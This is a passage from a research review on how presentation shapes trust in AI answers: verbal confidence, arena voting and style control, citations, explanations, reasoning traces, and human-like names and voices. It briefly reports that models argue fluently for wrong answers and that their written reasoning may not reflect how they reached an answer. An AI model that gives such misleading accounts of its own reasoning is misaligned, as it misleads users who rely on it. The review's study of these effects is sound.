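In the second experiment, the confidence that a model expressed in words strongly affected how much people believed its answers. They believed answers least when the explanation began "I am not sure", more when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most when it began "I am sure". This suggested, as a remedy, having the model express doubt when its own probabilities are low.

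Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with their existing data. They set two thresholds for the model's confidence and kept only the judgements where the explanation's wording matched the confidence level. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 0.65 or below, "somewhat sure" ones between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" ones above that. In the remaining judgements, people's calibration error fell for all three models, and the discrimination gap shrank by between a third and two thirds.

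These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, people's AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still better than the 0.589 with default explanations. The benefit also appeared in a further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less sure.

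Better judgement of the model did not lead participants to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it. Outside an experiment, they could look up the answer. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

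### How votes become a ranking

Most evidence on formatting comes from arenas, websites where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arenas turn these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the formula in its plainest form:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

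Each β is the strength of one AI model. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 0.405 gives the stronger one a 60% chance. Arenas usually rescale the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. A lead of 100 points then means winning about 64% of the time.

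In this formula, the only thing that can explain a win is which model wrote the answer. If voters like long answers, a long-winded model gets a higher strength for it. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two texts:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here z₁ might be the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and z₂ the difference in bold text. Each γ is the weight of the corresponding feature in the votes. The calculation can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's answers vary in length and formatting. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the weight for length goes up.

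Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.405, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. If the weight for length is 0.249, length accounts for 0.249 of that 0.405. The remaining 0.156 is the difference in strength, so A would be expected to win only 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

### Style control at Chatbot Arena

The figure of 0.249 comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced style control at Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, controlled for length in tokens and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It divided each difference between two answers by the sum of their values, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

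Length had by far the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer had about 28% higher odds of winning, where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The weights for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019) correspond to only 2% or 3% higher odds. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 and the weight for bold text rose to 0.056. Much of the apparent preference for formatting therefore overlapped with a preference for length.

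The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

In April 2025, the Chatbot Arena team extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang et al., 2025) by adding the number of emoji and the tone of each answer, which a Gemini model classified from very negative to very positive. Length again had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. The next largest was −0.043, for a negative tone. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, and the weight for emoji was close to zero, at −0.004.

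Scale AI found a similar preference for longer answers among users of its own chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate the wait with more thorough work. This fits the experiment by Tan and colleagues, where a delay made answers seem more thoughtful. But Scale AI did not assign the delays at random, so slow answers may have been better in ways it did not measure.

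### The French arena

The most detailed analysis is by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*. They studied 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and ranked 116 models. They left out ties and measured only the text on the screen when the user voted.

The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer with one standard deviation more of each feature. All the figures are adjusted for which model wrote the answer.

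| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Between two evenly matched models, 19% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, and 11% higher odds raise it to about 53%. The last column uses about 127,000 votes because some language measures were missing for the rest. On those votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% before adding length and language, so the drop to 11% does not come from the smaller sample.

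Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Long answers usually have more headings, lists and bold text, so the estimate for any one feature depends on which others are in the formula. The estimate for bold text was the most stable among the formatting features. Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50, had a larger association (+16.8%) that hardly depended on length. Standard readability scores added little.

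Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds. This figure is not comparable with the much larger one from Chatbot Arena, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in length instead of the relative one and included many more features that overlap with length.

Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. When people voted after a single exchange, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, even after the adjustment for length and language. When they voted after two or more exchanges, it was associated with 3.1% higher odds. This resembles the finding that a website's looks influence people most when they have little experience to judge by. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have asked different questions or read more carefully.

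The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the company's more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Even so, the adjusted and unadjusted ratings correlated at .93.

### Bias or quality?

These results would show a bias only if length and formatting swayed voters regardless of content. Better models might also write more complete and better organised answers, in which case style control would remove part of what makes them better. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models which format more heavily tend to have higher ratings (r = .60), but that correlation is consistent with both explanations.

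Some details suggest that voters respond to something useful in length and formatting. Among shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. We would expect this if longer answers are often more complete, since a very short answer is more likely to leave out something the user needs. Bold text was strongly associated with winning when people asked for advice (+38.9%) but not when they asked for a translation, where emphasis has little use. However, the researchers sorted prompts into tasks with rough keyword rules, and some groups were small. They also cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials.

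If formatting were purely a bias, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks and found no such improvement. The unadjusted ranking correlated at .717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to .703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to .635. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. However, each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models and none of the differences was statistically significant, so the adjusted ranking could be a better or worse measure of ability. The Epoch comparison also left out some of the models whose positions change most under style control, including GPT-5.3.

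Arena votes also measure preference rather than trust. Someone may vote for a longer answer because it is more useful or interesting while believing both answers, or neither. Many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no correct answer. An arena voter compares two answers, whereas a chatbot user typically sees one and has to decide whether to accept it. Arena results matter for trust mainly because developers use similar preferences to train and promote their models.

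*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The evaluators may have noticed the factual errors and considered them minor, so the finding does not show that they believed them.

### Changing only the presentation

The arena data cannot show whether formatting makes people believe an answer. That would take an experiment that adds bold text or lists to some copies of the same right and wrong answers and measures how often people accept each version. No such experiment appears to have been published. Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment on how formatting affects votes, and suggest that formatting should influence people more in single exchanges than in longer conversations. In several examples in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding bold text or lists turned a losing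 answer into the winner, but the judge was GPT-4, not a person.

More evidence exists on processing fluency, or how easily people can read an answer. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) tested different ways for an AI writing tool to display its text. The words appeared in the normal order at one of three speeds, backwards, or in random order. People trusted the tool more when the text appeared in the normal order, whatever the speed. Fluency could explain this result, but the unusual orders may simply have looked like a fault. One participant said the text "almost even seemed like it was erroring".

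Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, compared ease of reading with faithfulness to a source. They told 306 people that a system had translated English texts into Chinese and back. In fact, the researchers had prepared two English versions of each text. ChatGPT wrote an easy-to-read one, and a researcher made the other by restoring some of the lost content. Each participant saw the original text next to one of the versions.

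For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher in quality than the easier one (5.85 compared with 5.27 out of 7) and trusted the system more (7.43 compared with 6.70 out of 10). For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words, the two versions received almost the same quality ratings (5.23 and 5.21) and did not differ significantly in trust, even though the easier version had lost far more of the original. Of all the content words in the original and the easier version, only 14% appeared in both, compared with 45% for the more faithful version.

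People rewarded faithfulness when they could follow the original, so they did not judge the text on readability alone. When the original was difficult, the missing content made no difference to their ratings. They may not have noticed what was missing, or the easier wording may have made up for it. The comparison is also weakened because Mao and colleagues tested the two versions in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when people were rapidly becoming more familiar with AI. Both versions were much easier to read than the *Meditations*, so a larger difference in readability might have had an effect.

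## Citations, explanations and displayed reasoning

Many assistants link to sources, give reasons for their answers, or show some of the reasoning that came before an answer. Unlike bold text or a tidy layout, these features can reveal a mistake, since a linked page may contradict the answer or a calculation may contain a visible error. But they also make an answer look well supported to someone who never opens the link or follows the calculation.

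Experiments on citations seem to conflict. In two, links raised trust, reportedly even when some were irrelevant or broken. In a third, links led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different outcomes. Findings on explanations are more consistent, and there is still little evidence on displayed reasoning.

### Citations and stated trust

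Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed its web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it.

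Some participants got relevant citations and others got random ones. The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so the model had not drawn on those pages. The random citations were links the researchers had found for other participants' questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. According to the paper, trust rose even when the citations were random, but its figures support this only weakly. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random. That left trust only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and the paper reports no direct test of that difference.

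It is also unclear why random citations did worse than relevant ones. The two kinds looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, and people did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Checking so few answers could lower the average by 0.27 points only if each checked answer lost nearly 3 points. Yet the answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55. Part of the difference is probably chance, and the same may be true of the difference between answers with citations and answers without them. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if ten different people had given them, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

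People who checked citations more often gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues explain this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they already doubt the answer. Checking could also cause doubt, and the correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right. But people who had checked a random citation did not rate the chatbot's next answers any lower, which suggests that checking had little effect on their trust.

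A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 American adults who matched the population in gender and ethnicity and roughly in age. Everyone read the same answers to nine search queries, such as whether gun control leads to more crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search summaries in early 2024. One group saw them with clickable links and another saw them without. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

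Links raised this score by 0.09 points. When the researchers randomly reassigned people to groups 500 times, only about 3% of the shuffles produced a gap as large, so the effect is probably real. But it is tiny, at about 0.07 standard deviations of the ratings, compared with about 0.17 for citations in Ding and colleagues. Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics. They had more effect on people without a college degree and on people who had not worked in technology.

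Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are incorrect or invented, but their test was mild. In seven of the nine answers, they replaced one link and left the others working. Five of the replacements were broken and two led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from no change. People either missed one bad link among good ones or did not mind it. The experiment did not test how they would react if every source were invented.

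In one unaltered answer, about government policy to fight inflation, Google's system listed some measures for fighting *deflation* and cited an article with "Deflation" in the title. Links significantly raised trust in this answer, although readers could have noticed the error from the link's address or the page itself. The vaccine answer also misreported its source, but links did not significantly change trust in it.

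A made-up statistic affected trust more than links did. Some participants saw a line giving the percentage of users who had found the AI's information on the topic helpful, but the researchers had picked the number at random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the number was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95. A general explanation of how AI search works, adapted from Google's own, had no effect on average.

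### Citations and wrong answers

Neither experiment recorded whether people accepted wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, based on children's books of odd facts, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question, correctly half the time, and participants then gave their own final answer. Every participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages tended to be accurate.

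The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two rows show discriminability and response bias, calculated from these averages.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discriminability, d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
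| Response bias, c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Discriminability rose by about 0.5, while the general tendency to accept answers hardly changed, which is the effect expected of an informative cue. Even with sources, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

Discriminability was negative without sources because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than the right ones. Sources may help less on questions where people already have a reasonable idea of the answer.

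Kim and colleagues also collected ratings. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their rating of it as a basis for action from 2.91 to 4.59. Yet people accepted these wrong answers less often with sources than without. Someone who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources make wrong answers more convincing. The trust scores in the other two experiments are ratings of this kind, so they do not contradict the finding that good sources help people reject errors.

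The tasks also differed. Kim and colleagues asked people to answer a factual question that a linked page could settle. Li and Aral asked people to rate answers, many of them about disputed policies that no single page could settle. Ding and colleagues also asked only for ratings, and their random links led to unrelated pages. Participants in those two experiments had little reason to open a link.

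Even in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, participants accepted it 63% of the time if they had opened a source and 76% if they had not. When the answer came without sources, they accepted 80.5% of the wrong ones. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so reading the page may not explain the whole difference.

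How often people check could decide whether links do more good than harm. Suppose links make people who don't open them 3 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer, and make people who do open them 17 points less likely. If *q* is the share of answers that people check, the overall change in points is

(1 − q) × 3 − q × 17

If links lower acceptance of wrong answers by 17 percentage points when people check and raise it by 3 points when they don't, the two effects cancel out when people check 15% of answers. At 10%, about the rate in Ding and colleagues, links would raise acceptance of wrong answers by 1 point. At 25%, about the rate in Kim and colleagues, they would lower it by 2 points. The 17-point figure is close to the gap between people who opened a source and people who had none. The 3-point increase is only an assumption, and Kim and colleagues found no such increase,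 since even people who left the links unopened accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who had no links.

The calculation also depends on the linked pages containing the correct answer. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or broken links would presumably not help and might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with sources that are irrelevant or support the wrong answer.

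### Explanations

Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers. In a study by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but not significantly so. People also felt more confident in their final answer, whether or not it was right, and were far less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers without sources, the share who would have asked one fell from 65% to 28%.

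Adding an explanation also cancelled most of the protection that sources gave against accepting wrong answers. People accepted 68.2% of wrong answers with sources alone and 76.9% with sources and an explanation. They may have found the explanation sufficient without checking the sources. They opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation (25.0% compared with 28.2% for right answers), although this difference could be due to chance.

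The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, or why the wrong one was, and it wrote a plausible paragraph in both cases. A language model can usually argue for a mistake about as fluently as for the truth, so a reader who does not know the subject has little basis for telling which is which. The researchers report that these explanations resembled what ChatGPT writes when people just ask it the question.

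An explanation sometimes reveals that the answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and with only three such answers, something else about those questions may have made people doubtful.

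An explanation, then, can help to the extent that it contains visible errors when the answer is wrong. This creates an awkward incentive for developers, because as models get better at writing consistent text, their remaining errors may come with fewer of the contradictions that help readers catch them.

### Displayed reasoning

Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace often contains false starts and second thoughts, so in principle it could reveal more about an answer's weaknesses than an explanation written afterwards to defend it. Some companies show users the trace itself, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have generally shown a summary.

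Readers easily take a model's explanation for a record of how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its explanations reflected, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers, and some pointed to the step-by-step form. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. Other research supports their caution, finding that the reasoning a model writes does not always match what determined its answer.

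Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affected 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. The first group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, the second saw a short passage of reasoning, and the third saw a longer one.

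In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had the same two scores for each candidate, one for education and one for experience. In the last 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. The table shows how often participants' final decisions matched the AI's.

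| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Extra information the AI lacked | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

When participants and the AI had the same information, showing the AI's reasoning raised agreement with it by 1.3 to 2 percentage points, and the smaller of these increases could be due to chance. When participants had an important score that the AI lacked, showing the reasoning raised agreement by 4 to 4.4 points, or less than one extra decision in 20. Participants still relied on their own knowledge, since agreement fell by about 9 points or more in every group once they had the extra score. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference.

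Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people neglect what they know. Their evidence is that the extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 points with short reasoning and 15.0 points with long reasoning. But a smaller improvement doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. They also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was a good strategy. People who saw reasoning therefore started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve. It is also unclear how much of the added agreement was with wrong recommendations.

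Participants read a rewritten version of Gemini's reasoning, not the raw trace. The researchers had a model turn the reasoning into three reasons for the final decision, in the first person and as if it were still working out what to do. The short version gave just one line of argument for the same decision. The rewriting largely removed any hesitation or opposing evidence. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a one-sided argument presented as thinking, which may be close to what users see when a product summarises a model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of traces that include the model's doubts.

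### Traces, and arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared real reasoning traces with several kinds of explanation. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them problems from India's engineering entrance exam, which most of them could follow but not solve. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

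Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one addition, which was the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The rates in the table are from the paper, and the last two rows are again calculated from them.

| | Answer only | Trace | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
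| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Judgements that were correct | 53.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Discriminability, d′ | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Response bias, c | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.42 | −0.19 |

The paper's main conclusion is that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not support this conclusion for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and nearly the same share of wrong ones. They judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. Taken at face value, these results put traces among the most informative additions.

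The rest of the paper does not resolve the discrepancy. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and they write that traces and explanations significantly increased it. But in their results, it was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. They also describe two-sided arguments as the only addition that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but summaries also did both, to a lesser extent. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, those with traces judged answers most accurately, at 58.9%.

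The evidence is also too weak to conclude that traces are informative. Each rate for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 63% for traces and from 37% to 57% for two-sided arguments. The real uncertainty is greater, because these intervals treat several judgements by the same person as independent. Reliably detecting a difference as large as that between 54.2% and 46.9% would take more than 700 judgements of wrong answers per group.

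The paper's regressions, which account for differences between participants, give firmer support to two comparisons. People who saw arguments on both sides judged answers more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = .032). They were also less likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the argument in favour (p = .017). One-sided arguments are therefore probably worse than two-sided ones for catching errors, but how traces compare with either is unknown.

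After each judgement, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. About 55% of the answers whose traces participants found helpful were right, compared with 44% of the others (calculated from the paper's percentages). Finding a trace helpful was therefore very strongly related to accepting the answer, but only weakly related to the answer being right. Some participants may have first decided that an answer was wrong and then called its trace unhelpful.

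The one-sided argument raised acceptance by about 14 points for right answers and 4 points for wrong ones, nearly the same effect as the explanations in Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment, which raised it by 11 and 5 points. The two studies used very different questions and participants, so the similar results give some confidence that such explanations increase acceptance in general. The explanations may also carry a little information about whether an answer is right, because acceptance rose more for right answers in both studies.

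A weakness of presenting both sides is that the model has to argue against every answer, including correct ones. In the paper's example, DeepSeek had solved an integral correctly, but the case against its answer lists mistakes it had not made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Readers can benefit only if they can tell that the objections are stronger when the answer is wrong. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately were right 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. The samples are small, but invented objections could plausibly unsettle people who would otherwise have judged correctly.

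### What makes supporting material informative

A citation or an explanation helps users tell right answers from wrong ones when its content differs between the two and users can see the difference. Its presence alone doesn't help if every answer has one. The sources in Kim and colleagues' study helped because the linked pages usually contained the correct fact, whether or not Theta answered correctly. The population figures that contradicted Theta's claim about Brazil helped too. Users have nothing to compare when they don't hover over a bracketed number, or when the explanation is a fluent argument that the model could have written for either answer.

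Sources could help users judge an answer if an assistant showed them only when it had found a page that supports the answer. People already use sources this way. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". But the researchers had removed the links regardless of whether the answer was right, so a missing link was not evidence of a wrong answer. If a product attaches some link to every answer, the links still make its answers seem more credible, but users can no longer use their presence to tell which answers are supported.

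How much supporting material helps also depends on what the user knows. Anyone who can do simple arithmetic can spot a contradiction between two population figures, but someone who cannot integrate won't see an error in an integral. For that person, the derivation makes the answer look more credible, as a polished layout would, without helping them check it. A link to a page that states the answer plainly may be more useful to them than a correct and complete explanation, because they can compare the two answers without following the mathematics.

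As in the earlier worked example, whether extra acceptance helps depends on how accurate the assistant is, and the rates in Kim and colleagues show when explanations help. With Theta right half the time, people got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If the same rates held for an assistant that is right 95% of the time, they would get 71.3% right with sources alone and 77.1% with both. Adding the explanation helps once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time.

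## Names, faces and voices

Unlike citations and explanations, which can contain evidence about an answer, a name, face or voice usually contains none, because it stays the same whether the answer is right or wrong. These features are anthropomorphic cues, which invite people to treat a machine as human-like. Newer experiments mostly find that the cues make an assistant seem more human without making people trust it more, though a spoken voice is a partial exception. Two well-known earlier experiments, one with a talking car and one with a talking chatbot, had seemed to show that the cues raise trust.

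### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves proposed that people treat computers socially without meaning to. According to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, they reasoned that human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, so a computer that praises someone sets off the same automatic reactions as a person would. Nass and Reeves distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that a thing has human qualities. In studies reviewed in *Talking body*, people thought better of a computer when it was labeled a teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them.

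In an influential experiment from 1994, students used a computer that taught them facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. They then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Students who used the same computer seemed to be sparing its feelings, although it had no face or voice and never used the word "I".

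That experiment had about ten people per group. When Heyselaar repeated it with 132 people, the average was 5.7 on both computers. She suggests that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar, and that the same could happen with chatbots. Another possible explanation is that people today assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both. A desktop computer with scripted text is far less human-like than a current assistant, so the result does not show that people have stopped responding socially to chatbots.

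*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) argues that people see human qualities in things more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand a thing's behaviour, and when they want company. A name, face or voice would work mainly by bringing humans to mind. The desire to understand and the desire for company vary between people, so the same cue should affect some users, such as lonely ones, more than others.

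### A car called Iris

Two of these psychologists then ran an experiment often cited as evidence that human-like design raises trust. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had an autonomous car that could steer and control its speed, and some had the same autonomous car with a female identity, the name Iris and a recorded human voice. The voice followed much the same script that an experimenter read to people in the nameless autonomous car.

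People answered questions about the car after a six-minute drive. During the next drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car. The researchers treated calmness as a sign of trust, so they measured how much each person's heart rate rose and had students watch videos of the drivers and rate how startled each one looked.

People in the autonomous car named Iris were calmer than people in the nameless one, by 0.68 standard deviations, and blamed the car less for the crash. But their stated trust was not significantly higher (p = .14). The paper's overall trust score, which was 0.48 standard deviations higher for Iris, averages the stated and physical measures. Calmness is an indirect measure of trust, and people may have stayed calm for other reasons, such as having a steady voice for company.

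Waytz and colleagues also report that the human-like features raised trust by making the car seem to have a mind. They measured this partly by asking how smart the car was and how well it could anticipate events and plan a route. Someone who rates the car highly on those questions is already close to saying that it drives well. The experiment also could not show overreliance, because the crash was practically unavoidable and participants had no decision to get wrong.

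### Speech and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language-model assistant 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same text answers, but some people also heard them in a synthetic female voice. Separately, the researchers varied whether answers opened with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

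Speech made the assistant seem slightly more human-like, by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. People who heard the answers spoken also rated them as more accurate, and the gain was larger for health questions than for medication and career questions. But speech did not change how trustworthy they rated the assistant overall, and it had no general effect on whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

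The word "I" had less effect and did not make the assistant seem more human. It raised accuracy ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for answers about careers, for no obvious reason.

The accuracy ratings are the best causal evidence that a human-like cue can increase belief in an assistant's answers. However, the voice may have raised the ratings by making answers easier to take in rather than by sounding human, since people with speech received every answer in two forms at once. Comparing a natural voice with an obviously mechanical one would help separate the two explanations.

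Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made the same comparisons in a later paper, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. They again found that speech made the assistant seem more human-like and more accurate, and that the word "I" had no general effect. The 1,530 participants came from four generations. Adults aged 18 to 26 trusted the assistant less than older people did, but there was no sign that the voice affected one generation more than another. The two papers share a design and possibly some participants, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

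### Names

Two experiments on financial advice produced conflicting results about naming an automated adviser. In one, by Hermann and Alberhasky, 298 people imagined receiving investment advice from their romantic partner, an automated adviser, or an automated adviser called Alex (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*). People said they would follow Alex as readily as their partner, and more readily than the nameless adviser.

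Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found that a human name made no difference. Their 1,256 participants, most of them American, chatted with a simulated adviser that recommended an investment. The researchers tested all eight combinations of name (David or a code such as bot#156), picture (a photo of a person or an image of a computer) and style (friendly, with small talk, or distant and procedural).

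The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness most, by 0.29 points on a 7-point scale. The photo raised it by 0.20 points, which was borderline statistically significant, and the name by less than 0.01. No cue or combination of cues significantly changed cognitive trust (trust in the adviser's competence) or affective trust (trust in its goodwill).

Both experiments could be right, because people who imagine an adviser know little else about it besides its name, whereas people who have chatted with it can also judge it by the conversation. Similarly, research on websites found that appearance mattered most when people had little experience of the site. People using a real assistant are much more like the participants who chatted with David than those who imagined Alex.

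### Faces and avatars

The photo in the experiment by Reani and colleagues did not change trust, and other studies of faces provide weaker evidence. In *Friendly-Bot* (Bae, Lee and Hahn, 2023), Korean adults discussed personal experiences with a chatbot that had either a robot picture or a cartoon-like woman's face and the name Minzy. The robot scored higher for trust (25.4 compared with 21.4), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .055), and the analysis covered only 24 people spread over ten groups. The study is too small to show that faces reduce trust, but it does not support the idea that they raise it.

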